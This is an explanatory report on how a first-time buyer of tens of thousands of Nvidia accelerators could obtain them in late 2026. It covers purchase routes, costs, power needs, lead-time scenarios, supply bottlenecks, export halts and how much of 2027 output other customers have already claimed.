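# Waiting times and vendor allocation for new owners of large AI clusters

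## What a new cluster owner has to buy, and who makes it

Companies train and run large AI models on accelerators, chips specialized for the arithmetic these models use. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American chip designer Nvidia; Google's TPUs are another family. Training a large model uses thousands of accelerators at once, and a set of accelerators networked for such work is called a cluster.

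Most developers rent their clusters from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Nscale, whose main business is renting out accelerators. The hardware is in somebody else's building, and the provider can suspend or end the customer's access. Such a cloud cutoff can take effect within a day, since the provider only has to close an account.

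A developer that buys its own accelerators no longer depends on a cloud provider, but it does depend on a seller, and only a handful of companies sell frontier accelerators (those of the newest generation on the market) in large numbers. Whether a chipmaker can stop such a developer by refusing to supply it depends largely on how many accelerators the developer already has. Ending deliveries cuts off new supply, the accelerators a developer has yet to receive, but its owned stock, the accelerators it already has, keeps running. A new cluster owner is a buyer that wants tens of thousands of accelerators for its own use and has never bought on that scale. It starts with almost no owned stock, so it is most exposed before its first large delivery.

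### From design file to finished rack

Nvidia owns no chip factories. In its *Annual Review* (2026), which includes its yearly report to the US securities regulator, Nvidia describes a "fabless" strategy in which it designs the products and relies on suppliers for every phase of manufacturing. Its newest large system in late 2026 is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack (a computer the size of a tall cabinet) that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors) and the networking chips that link them.

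Nvidia sends the design file for a Rubin GPU to the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC, which makes the processor and joins it to memory from other firms. A manufacturer in Taiwan then assembles the racks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarized the supply chain this way in *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive.

TSMC starts with wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. It prints circuits onto each wafer, then cuts the wafer into separate rectangles called dies. Nvidia announced on November 17, 2026, that TSMC uses its 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes for Vera Rubin. Those are trade names for two generations of TSMC's technology. Nvidia's annual report also lists Samsung as a supplier of wafers.

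Ordinary memory chips can't feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy, so accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor. Nvidia's three HBM suppliers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists 20.7 terabytes of the current version, HBM4, in a Vera Rubin rack, which is about 288 gigabytes per GPU.

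Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and memory stacks into one accelerator, on a shared base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Two packaging companies, Amkor and SPIL, are adding their own capacity for Nvidia. The package also needs a substrate, a small layered board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Nvidia has substrate supply agreements with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea. A shortage at any one of these steps delays finished accelerators.

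Contractors then assemble and test the products. Nvidia's annual report lists Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet among them. Workers mount the GPUs and CPUs on trays, slide the trays into the rack, and connect them through NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed link, so that software can treat the 72 GPUs as one large machine. The finished rack has about 1.3 million components, weighs about 4,000 pounds and requires liquid cooling. Hashrate Index puts the assembly time at about two hours, down from two days for the earlier design. Besides whole racks, Nvidia delivers subsystems and modules that other firms build into their own servers, according to the *Business* section of its annual report.

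Many companies take part in this last stage. Nvidia (2026) counted more than 350 factories in 30 countries working on Vera Rubin when it announced the start of full production on May 31. Volume shipments began in the third quarter, and Nvidia reported in August that racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. These first five companies all rent out computing.

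The manufacturers' responsibility ends sooner than a new owner might expect. Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) examined purchase orders for the GB300 NVL72, the rack that preceded Vera Rubin. The price in those orders covered the rack only as far as the seller's loading dock, so the buyer was responsible for transporting it, installing it and connecting it to power, cooling and the network.

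### Buying from Nvidia, or through a server maker

A buyer of tens of thousands of accelerators can arrange the purchase directly with Nvidia. Huang told Patel that the two sides first work out a forecast, because chips and data centers take a long time to build, and the buyer then places a purchase order. He said that talk makes no difference until the order arrives, and that Nvidia would take an order for a single graphics card or for $100 billion of equipment. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its accounts, lists AI model makers and cloud companies as direct customers, alongside server makers and distributors.

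Hyperscalers typically buy servers directly from a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn or Quanta, which builds them to the hyperscaler's requirements, rather than through a brand-name server company. These direct sales made up 53.9% of the $166 billion spent on servers worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez (2026) of the market research firm IDC. Their figures cover all types of server, so they give only a rough idea of how accelerators are sold.

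The other way is to order from a server maker such as Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo or Hewlett Packard Enterprise. The server maker buys from Nvidia, completes or integrates the system, and resells it with installation and support. Nvidia calls the final buyer an indirect customer. This route is attractive to a company that has never run a data center. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, Supermicro offers the racks in blocks of 1,152 GPUs and includes the site survey, project design, cooling equipment and deployment.

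Large buyers use this route too. SemiAnalysis' *How Dell Is Beating Supermicro*, written at an earlier stage of the market, identified CoreWeave, Tesla and Elon Musk's AI company xAI as the three biggest GPU buyers that went through server makers. The route has since grown. Stolarski and colleagues found that Dell's server revenue rose 165% in a year, to $22.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The two routes also overlap. Huang told Patel that Nvidia had helped xAI to operate its own systems, so a buyer of that size may well deal with Nvidia's engineers even when it buys from Dell.

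Nvidia makes most of the important decisions even when a buyer orders through a server maker. Dell and Supermicro cannot deliver more Nvidia accelerators than Nvidia supplies to them, and Nvidia decides how many each receives and when. Nvidia also sets the price of its own parts, which accounted for more than 92% of the rack's value in the GB300 orders that Data Gravity examined. That leaves the server maker little room to compete on price, and that room is shrinking. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* reports that the trade newspaper DigiTimes found Nvidia is reducing the server makers' role and moving toward shipping complete systems.

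Nvidia also has some say over who the final buyer is. It keeps a list of Asian customers authorized to buy its advanced chips, and it cut that list by more than half in the months before July 2026, according to *Nvidia Just Cut Half Its Asia AI Chip Buyers*, which the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide wrote for its customers. A company that lost its place can reapply with proof of who owns it and of a working data center. The list restricts purchases through server makers only as far as they respect it, but they have a strong reason to, since they rely on Nvidia for their next shipment of chips.

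Nvidia's control over GPU supply gives it the means to steer customers between server makers, but doesn't show whether it does so, or in what order it serves customers when chips are short. SemiAnalysis rejected the popular explanation that Dell had gained customers because Nvidia favored it with extra GPUs, and pointed out that anyone could order a GPU server from either Dell or Supermicro at the time.

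### What 50,000 accelerators cost and consume

An order for 50,000 Rubin GPUs is a useful standard case. At 72 GPUs per rack, it requires 695 racks, which hold 50,040 GPUs.

Nvidia publishes no price list for these racks, so the available figures are analysts' estimates. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that a Vera Rubin rack would cost hyperscalers about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*. The GPUs, at $55,000 each, make up about half of that, and memory of all kinds makes up about a quarter. In June 2026, Bernstein, another bank, estimated $9.1 million, according to Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. Bernstein expected HBM4 to reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, bringing the HBM in each rack to more than $1 million, and expected Nvidia to pass the cost on.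 The higher estimate looked more plausible by late summer. On August 24, Channel Insider's *Nvidia AI Server Prices Reportedly Set to Rise More Than 15%* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that some of Nvidia's largest customers should expect increases of more than 15% in many cases, though Nvidia had not confirmed it.

A newcomer may pay more than either estimate implies. Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers paid about $4 million for the older GB300 rack, while the small orders in Data Gravity's sample came to just under $5 million per rack. Part of that gap may reflect a rise in memory prices between the two dates, and an order for 695 racks is not small, so it may get a better price than those orders did. But a first-time buyer is unlikely to get a hyperscaler's discount.

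The power figures are more reliable because Nvidia supplies them for the engineers who design the buildings. Nvidia gives 227 kilowatts per Vera Rubin rack at the highest power setting. This is the load that wiring and cooling must be able to handle, and actual use varies with the work. Hashrate Index gives about 190 kilowatts at the lower-power setting, which would reduce the total for 695 racks from 158 megawatts to 132.

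| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 (previous generation) |
|---|---|---|
| Price per rack | $7.8 million (Morgan Stanley) to $9.1 million (Bernstein) | just under $5.0 million (Data Gravity, small orders) |
| Price of 695 racks | $5.4 billion to $6.3 billion | about $3.5 billion |
| Maximum power per rack | 227 kW | 132 to 140 kW |
| Maximum power of 695 racks | 158 MW | 92 to 97 MW |

The prices and power figures in the table exclude the site. Data Gravity calculated that getting a GB300 rack working in an existing, suitable building raises its cost from about $5.0 million to $5.7 million. For 695 racks, that would add nearly $0.5 billion, which still excludes the building, the storage and the main network switches that connect the racks into one cluster. Supermicro allots 5 megawatts to each block of 16 racks. The racks draw at most 3.6 megawatts, which leaves the rest for cooling and other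 equipment. At that rate, 50,000 accelerators need a site with about 217 megawatts.

This is a very large purchase for a new cluster owner, but the whole order would have added only about 3% to Nvidia's data center revenue, which was $194 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia could therefore lose such a customer without much financial harm. The buyer needs a finished site as well as the money. Huang told Patel that if a customer's data center is not ready to receive its order, Nvidia may serve somebody else first.

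## Lead time: what it measures and how long the wait is

Lead time is the time between a firm order and delivery. This definition is clear enough for a single server, but for an order of 695 racks people use the term for three different lengths of time.

The press usually reports the quoted wait, which is how long a server maker tells a customer to expect before a few servers arrive. A bulk order also has a delivery span, the time from the first rack to the last, because no factory finishes hundreds of racks on the same day. A developer training a model cares most about the time to a working cluster, which runs from the order until the racks have power, cooling and a tested network. A seller can therefore honestly quote 14 weeks to a buyer that will wait more than a year for a working cluster.

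A quoted wait also starts only when the newcomer places its order, so it leaves out the months spent beforehand on its forecast with Nvidia, the contract and the financing.

### Quotes from September to December 2026

In September 2026, quoted waits for a server with Nvidia GPUs ranged from about two weeks to a year. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026), published in the trade magazine CRN, reports lead times from companies that install such systems for customers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts said Dell and MSI were quoting him 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two. A director at a large reseller, speaking anonymously, said enterprises would wait eight to 12 months just to receive their equipment, and longer to use it in production. Some resellers faced waits of up to a year.

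Supermicro's lead time was two weeks because it had built some models before anyone ordered them, a gamble that Rudometkin said was succeeding. Two weeks is the time to ship a finished machine, whereas 12 to 16 weeks is the time to get one from a maker without stock. No vendor keeps 695 finished racks in stock for a first-time buyer, so the two-week figure has little bearing on a large cluster.

The long quotes are harder to explain. The anonymous director was describing enterprises that keep their data out of the cloud, which are probably small customers by Nvidia's standards. They buy through a reseller that is waiting for a server maker. The wait also depends on the model, because a shortage of one part can delay one configuration and leave another on time. Memory was the tightest constraint Nvidia reported in August. Martin's interviewees did not give the size of the orders, so nobody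 can tell how much of the gap comes from the customer and how much from the product.

By late November, Taiwanese manufacturers were quoting longer lead times than Dell and MSI had in September. 东方财富网's *英伟达B300 GPU交期大幅拉长 消费显卡产能恐遭进一步挤压* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, gives 14 to 26 weeks for new orders of the GB300 rack. It gives 26 to 40 weeks for the B300, a same-generation GPU that server makers put into eight-GPU machines. The article doesn't explain why the larger system would arrive sooner, but manufacturers may have set aside more capacity for it.

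These widely repeated numbers come from one source, the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Both 新浪财经 (2026) and Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks*, credit the newspaper, so the repetition doesn't confirm the numbers. The brief 新浪财经 article also gives a wait of 26 to 40 weeks for both products, which overstates the wait for a GB300 rack. None of the three articles gives a lead time for Vera Rubin.

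In the same week, sellers were trying to find new buyers for GPUs, including thousands of finished B300s, because the US government had just restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, according to a CNBC report relayed on November 26 by 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*. Four days later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. A factory can have a 40-week queue for new orders while chips it has already built sit unsold because the intended customer dropped out. A newcomer could buy a few thousand accelerators this way, but not close to 50,000.

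Export rules then made the quotes less dependable. Since November 19, sellers have needed a US license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping to the four Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro told their buyers there about the halt, and while it lasts, a buyer in Singapore can't rely on a 14-week quote.

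The trouble may extend well beyond those countries. Nvidia told its partners in late November to halt all server shipments, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*. Even orders Nvidia had already approved must repeat its trade compliance review, which usually takes eight weeks or longer. Customers awaiting shipments to the restricted countries cannot yet reapply.

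It is unclear how complete the halt is. *輝達傳急令台廠暫停出貨！仁寶、華碩入列 連已批准訂單也得重審* (徐, 2026) lists the Taiwanese manufacturers Compal and Asus among the companies told to pause. On the same day, December 6, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Reviews Shipments Involving Taiwan as Server Makers Report Operations* (2026) quoted Asus as saying that its deliveries were continuing under the applicable rules, and Compal as saying that its operations were normal. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a total stop, but they are compatible with a pause on orders under review. A buyer in the United States should probably allow for an extra two months' wait without assuming it will happen.

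### How the wait has changed since 2023

Waits have been this long before and then shortened. In 2023 customers typically waited eight to 11 months for the H100, then Nvidia's leading accelerator. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that the wait had fallen to three to four months by February 2024.

Long waits returned with Blackwell, the generation that includes the B300 and GB300. In October 2024 Nvidia's managers told Morgan Stanley that customers such as Google, Meta and Microsoft had already bought the next 12 months of production. A new customer would therefore have to wait until late 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs for AI are effectively 'sold out'*. Nvidia had also lost time redesigning the first Blackwell chips to fix a packaging problem.

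The move from launch to volume production then added more delay. In March 2025, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce expected Nvidia to launch the GB300 in the second quarter but rack shipments to pick up only in the fourth, because the new design needed longer testing. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* attributes slow rack shipments in early 2025 to complex assembly.

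Rubin had similar trouble. TrendForce's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026), published in April, cut Rubin's expected share of Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments for the year from 29% to 22% and raised Blackwell's from 61% to 71%. Nvidia's suppliers still had to validate the new HBM4 memory, and Nvidia was switching to a new network interconnect and dealing with much higher power use and more demanding liquid cooling.

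Suppliers were more confident by the summer. In June, Lee (2026) reported in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26* that they expected the product transition to end that quarter and shipments to rise from the next. Huang made the same promise in July, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, but he did not address a rumor that the Kyber NVL144, a later and larger rack, had been delayed from 2027 to 2028.

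The forecast of a third-quarter ramp was accurate. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, its first quarter of volume sales, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That was about 19% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue for the quarter. Since Rubin sales were negligible in the first half of the year, even TrendForce's reduced forecast that Rubin would make up 22% of 2026 shipments looks hard to reach. In November, Lee and Li (2026) described Vera Rubin as supply-constrained in *Arm-based servers take the lead in 4Q26 growth*.

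TrendForce forecast in August that demand for GB300 racks would last into the first half of 2027, and that Vera Rubin racks would then increase in volume and become the year's largest product (蘇, 2026, *輝達AI機櫃換代潮！VR200接棒GB300 2027年產值飆破7100億美元*). A new buyer in December 2026 that insists on Rubin therefore joins a queue while production is still growing, whereas one that accepts the GB300 gets a mature product that its competitors are about to replace.

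### How long a bulk delivery takes

Most of the quotes above come from companies that sell or build servers, and probably concern orders far smaller than 50,000 accelerators. Buyers and sellers of whole clusters rarely publish their prices or delivery dates. Manufacturers also have some reason to overstate the wait, since customers who fear a long one order early. The quotes are decent evidence that waits lengthened in the autumn of 2026, but weak evidence of how long a particular large buyer would wait.

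东方财富网 reports that Taiwanese suppliers expected to complete most of the orders signed in the previous two quarters in the second or third quarter of 2027. If manufacturers fill orders roughly in sequence, orders take 10 to 12 months from signing to completion. That is much longer than the 14 to 26 weeks they quoted for a GB300, which would make sense if many of those orders are delivered in batches.

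Nvidia's first quarter of Rubin sales came to $20 billion, which is equivalent to about 2,560 racks at Morgan Stanley's $7.8 million per rack, or about 2,200 at Bernstein's $9.1 million. A round figure of 2,400 racks would contain about 173,000 GPUs, and the example order of 695 racks would have used up 29% of them. This rough estimate could be too high or too low, because some Rubin revenue comes from equipment outside the racks and some of a rack's price goes to other companies.

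The delivery span then depends on the share of output that Nvidia gives the newcomer:

delivery span in quarters = 695 ÷ (newcomer's share × racks produced per quarter)

A newcomer allocated 5% of output at the launch-quarter rate would receive 120 racks per quarter and wait nearly six quarters for the whole order. The wait would fall to about four quarters if output rose by half, and to about three if output doubled. A newcomer's real share is unknown, and doubling it would shorten the wait as much as doubling output.

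### An order placed in December 2026

Suppose a developer in the United States places a firm order for 695 racks in mid-December 2026. The time from the order until the whole cluster is working is max(L + D, P) + T, where L is the wait for the first rack, D is the delivery span, P is the time until the site is ready and T is the time for final connection and testing. The table assumes for now that the site is ready when the racks arrive, so only L, D and T matter.

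| | Short case | Middle case | Long case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
| Wait for first rack (L) | 14 weeks | 26 weeks | 60 weeks |
| Delivery span (D) | 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Connection and testing (T) | 4 weeks | 8 weeks | 12 weeks |
| First rack arrives | March 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Last rack arrives | June 2027 | March 2028 | February 2029 |
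| Whole cluster works | July 2027 | May 2028 | April 2029 |
| Time from order | 7 months | 17 months | 28 months |

The short case assumes that the buyer accepts the older GB300, receives its first racks at the bottom of the range quoted in November, and gets the rest within a single quarter. At just under $5 million per rack, that quarter's deliveries would equal about 4% of Nvidia's quarterly data center revenue outside Rubin. A first-time buyer would be unlikely to get so much unless other customers were giving up their places. Some may be doing so, as 东方财富网 reports that tight financing has led some neoclouds to postpone expansion. The case also assumes that Nvidia completes its export review while the manufacturer is building the racks.

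In the middle case, the buyer waits for Vera Rubin. No lead time quote has been published for it, so this case uses 26 weeks, the top of the GB300 range. The first delivery then arrives in June 2027, around when TrendForce expected Vera Rubin to take over from the GB300. The buyer receives 5% of output, which has doubled since the launch quarter, and the export review again causes no separate delay.

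The long case starts from the one-year waits that resellers reported in September and adds eight weeks for a review that begins only when the racks are ready to ship. It assumes that Rubin output rises by half instead of doubling and that the newcomer's share stays at 5%. This outcome is bad but not extreme, since Nvidia could give a newcomer less than 5%.

The times for connection and testing are guesses, and a company that has never run a cluster may well need longer. These guesses have little effect on the total time to a working cluster, which ranges from seven to 28 months. Most of that difference comes from the wait for the first rack and the delivery span, both of which depend on how Nvidia treats the order.

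A developer can start work before its last rack arrives. In the middle case, if deliveries are even, it has half of its racks by late October 2027 and could be training on 25,000 GPUs before the end of that year. While deliveries continue, the seller can still withhold much of the order. If Nvidia stopped deliveries in late October, the developer would keep those 25,000 GPUs but not receive the other 25,000.

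### When power sets the date

The table generously assumes a ready site. The example cluster needs about 217 megawatts, and a newcomer without a suitable building may wait longer for electricity than for chips. TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) reports that most US power markets generate enough electricity for the data centers already approved, and that the main bottleneck is transmission. The problem is worst in the area run by PJM, the largest US grid operator. Some newly proposed data centers face a wait of more than five years for a grid connection.

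Electrical equipment can also take years. In mid-2025 the average lead time for a large power transformer was about two and a half years, according to TrendForce. For transformers in the 345 to 765 kilovolt class it was four to five years, roughly double the wait in 2020. Switchgear, which controls and isolates circuits, was also scarce.

Suppose that the developer orders its transformers on the same day as its racks.

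| What the site still lacks in December 2026 | When it could have power |
|---|---|
| Nothing | immediately |
| A large transformer, at the average wait | mid-2029 |
| A transformer of 345 kilovolts or more | late 2030 to late 2031 |
| A grid connection, in the slowest queues | after 2031 |

A site that lacks only an ordinary large transformer would get power in mid-2029, after the last rack arrives even in the long case. In the middle case, the complete set of racks would sit idle for about 15 months. A shorter chip queue wouldn't help this buyer, who would do better to order the racks later. Huang has said that Nvidia may serve another customer when a data center isn't ready, so Nvidia might impose that delay anyway.

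These waits apply to a project that starts from nothing. A newcomer would do better to lease a building that already has power, take over a site whose developer ordered the transformers years ago, or install its own generators, as xAI did to get its first large cluster running quickly. Once a buyer has secured a site in one of these ways, the wait for chips determines when its cluster can start. In the short case, the first racks arrive in March 2027, so the site would have to be almost finished when the buyer places its order. PJM and other grid operators are working with the federal government to connect large data centers faster, which may shorten the queue for later projects.

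A buyer that planned its site around GB300 racks can't simply switch to Vera Rubin racks if its order slips, because the site may not have enough power. By TrendForce's figures, a Vera Rubin rack uses 50% more power than a GB300 rack, so a building with just enough power for 695 GB300 racks could run only 463 Vera Rubin racks, or about 33,000 GPUs.

In the long case, the developer would face the same difficulty again with Rubin Ultra, the generation after Rubin, which would go on sale before the developer received its first Rubin rack. TrendForce expects Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, with racks that consume about 660 kilowatts. The developer might want to change its order, but could do so only if the building's power and cooling could handle racks that draw nearly three times as much power as Rubin racks.

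## Output limits and existing orders: what is left for a newcomer

In the middle case above, the buyer waits nine months between its first rack and its last because the example gives it only 5% of Vera Rubin output, assuming total output is twice the launch-quarter rate. More production would shorten that wait, but other companies would have to build factories, which takes years. Nvidia could shorten it immediately by giving the newcomer a larger share.

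### The scarcest part sets the total

An accelerator needs processor dies, memory and a place on a packaging line, and extra supply of one can't make up for a lack of another. Monthly output is therefore the smallest of three numbers:

output = min(packaging capacity, memory stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator, good dies ÷ dies per accelerator)

A Rubin GPU has two large processor dies and eight memory stacks. Suppose that in one month the packaging lines can handle 500,000 GPUs and TSMC makes a million good dies, enough for 500,000 GPUs, but the memory makers deliver only 3.2 million stacks. Nvidia can then finish only 400,000 GPUs. Doubling the packaging capacity would not increase that number, but 10% more memory would add 40,000 GPUs, which is most of the example order.

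The packaging limit has its own formula:

accelerators per month = wafers per month × accelerators per wafer × yield

These wafers carry the shared bases on which TSMC mounts the dies and memory. A standard wafer is 300 millimeters across, with an area of about 70,700 square millimeters. If the base of one Rubin GPU covers 3,500 square millimeters, 20 would fit by area alone, but rectangles leave gaps around the edge of a disc, so 14 is more realistic. With an assumed yield (the fraction of packages that work) of 95%, each wafer gives 13.3 working GPUs, and 10,000 wafers per month give 133,000.

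TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity or how it divides that capacity among customers, so it is safer to work backward from a forecast of Nvidia's output. The Japanese bank Nomura expects Nvidia to ship 60,000 NVL72 racks in 2026 and 75,000 in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). The 2027 racks would contain 5.4 million GPUs, or 450,000 per month, which would need about 34,000 packaging wafers per month. If Nvidia had 60% of the industry's advanced packaging, the whole industry would need at least 56,000 wafers per month. Both wafer figures are minimums because Nvidia also sells GPUs outside these racks. The example order needs about 3,800 wafers, or three and a half days of Nvidia's rack production at the 2027 rate. Nomura's 2027 total covers every NVL72 rack, including the GB300, and is almost four times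 the Vera Rubin output in the middle case. The newcomer's 240 racks per quarter in that case would be about 1.3% of Nomura's total.

Memory is harder to estimate this way because the three makers can move some production between HBM and ordinary memory. The example order would take about 14,400 terabytes of HBM4. Each rack also needs low-power memory for its Vera CPUs, which is also scarce. Nvidia reduced the amount on each Vera Rubin module because its suppliers' preliminary allocations for 2027 were too small, according to TrendForce research described in Telecompaper's *Nvidia adjusts Vera CPU design to address memory supply shortfalls*. The change lets Nvidia build more modules from the same supply.

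The processor dies come from TSMC's most advanced production lines, which also make chips for phones and for Nvidia's rivals. Each die is near the largest size the machines can print, so only about 60 fit on a wafer. If 40 of them work, one wafer supplies 20 GPUs at two dies each, and the example order takes about 2,500 wafers. TSMC can't add much capacity quickly, since a new factory takes years to build and equip.

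Cheap parts can also hold up production. In late November Nomura cut its estimate of the 2026 supply of Rubin and Rubin Ultra GPUs by 19%, from 2.02 million to 1.63 million. 杨 (2026), in *受零部件缺货影响，野村下调Rubin出货目标19%*, attributes the cut to part shortages and the change to a new design, and expects some of the delayed racks to ship in early 2027. Besides HBM4, the scarce parts included circuit boards and the metal lids that carry heat away from the chip, according to 金融界's *野村证券下调英伟达Rubin系列2026年供应预测19%* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the bank's report. The 390,000 GPUs that Nomura cut from its estimate would fill the example order almost eight times.

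### How the main limit moved from packaging to memory

In his April 2026 interview with Patel, Huang said that packaging had largely caught up with demand and that bottlenecks last two to three years. By August, Nvidia's managers were talking mostly about memory. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

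Martin concluded from the call that memory was Nvidia's biggest constraint. When an analyst asked Huang for the key constraint, he talked about AI agents, land, power and buildings, and did not single out any component. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are better evidence of the constraint. They rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, primarily to buy memory, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

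Huang's April view and Nvidia's August position are compatible, because packaging can catch up while total output stays short. The next scarcest part then sets the limit. Even if each bottleneck clears on schedule under the two-to-three-year rule, a buyer may still face ten years of successive bottlenecks. If memory became the tightest limit in early 2026, it should ease in 2028 or early 2029 by that rule. That is too late for the middle case, in which the last rack arrives in March 2028.

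Nvidia has been paying for more capacity at nearly every step of its supply chain. In October 2026 it announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, and the extra supply will arrive from 2027 through 2028, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). Three weeks later, in November, it reached agreements with Kinsus, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, Amkor and SPIL. Kinsus plans to expand its substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Nvidia expects production to begin in the second half of 2027, but the target date for the additional capacity is the third quarter of 2028.

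These deals will do little for an order placed in December 2026 unless its wait is close to the long case. They also reserve capacity for Nvidia, not its customers, so a newcomer benefits only if Nvidia gives it some of the additional output.

### Backlog, supply commitments and "sold out"

Nvidia's backlog is the orders it has accepted from customers but not yet delivered. Its supply commitments are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its own suppliers. Reports on chip shortages often confuse the two. A large backlog is evidence of demand, while large supply commitments show only that Nvidia expects demand. A customer's forecast doesn't count as either until the customer places an order.

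"Sold out" usually means that the seller has assigned all its planned output for some period to particular customers, though the term has no accounting definition. Nvidia had done this with 12 months of Blackwell production by October 2024. A newcomer can still get chips from a sold-out seller if another customer cancels, can't pay, or has no building ready.

How easily a customer can cancel depends on how far its purchase has gone. It can revise a forecast freely. Once it has placed an order, its contract with Nvidia or the server maker determines whether it can withdraw and what that costs. Contracts for large clusters are private. A buyer that has paid a deposit, or agreed to pay even if it doesn't take the goods, is much less likely to cancel than one that has only sent a forecast, though a press report may count both as demand.

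Nvidia cannot cancel all its commitments to suppliers for free. In early 2025, the US government began requiring a license for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations, according to *Nvidia 10-Q for period ended October 26, 2025*, a summary of one of its quarterly reports. The charge would have been smaller if Nvidia could have canceled those purchases for free. So when a customer drops out after Nvidia has committed to the parts, Nvidia has a strong reason to find another buyer quickly.

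### How much of 2027 other customers have claimed

Some of the largest claims on future output are public. Nvidia announced in August that Amazon's cloud business will deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and July 2028, which is 40 times the example order. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments cover about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing through 2030, about 55 times the power of the example site.

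Nomura expects the neoclouds and Elon Musk's SpaceX and xAI, which it treats as one customer, to take most of the racks in 2027. Together they may account for 55% to 60% of purchases, as 杨 reports. SpaceX and xAI could add about 7 gigawatts of demand that year. SpaceX alone may take 20% to 40% of the racks, according to 金融界.

If Amazon's 2 million GPUs arrive evenly over eight quarters, all in NVL72 racks, Amazon will receive roughly 13,900 racks in 2027.

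| | Racks in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Nomura's forecast of total shipments | 75,000 |
| SpaceX, xAI and the neoclouds (55% to 60%) | 41,250 to 45,000 |
| Amazon, at an even pace | 13,900 |
| Left for everyone else | 16,100 to 19,900 |

Everyone else includes the newcomer, Microsoft, Google, Meta, governments and ordinary companies. The example order of 695 racks would be about 4% of the racks left for them. The estimate combines a bank's forecast with a company's announcement, and Amazon may well take some of its GPUs in smaller machines, which would leave more racks for others. The group in Nomura's forecast also may not have placed firm orders for all those racks. 杨 notes that SpaceX and the neoclouds still need buildings, power and financing before they can make the purchases they plan.

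### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments grew nearly eightfold in the year to October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion |
| April 2026 | $119 billion |
| July 2026 | $279 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion |

The January figure is from Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary*. Shilov reports the $390 billion, as does Schilling in *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Nvidia has renamed this item over time, so the earliest figures may not cover the same commitments as the later ones. Part of the growth also reflects higher memory prices rather than more memory.

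Under Nvidia's published payment schedule, about $92 billion of the July total was due by January 2027, $87 billion in the following fiscal year, $88 billion in the year after that and $12 billion later. Nvidia's entire cost of revenue was $24 billion in the quarter that ended in July, so it had agreed to pay for supplies over the next two quarters at nearly twice that rate.

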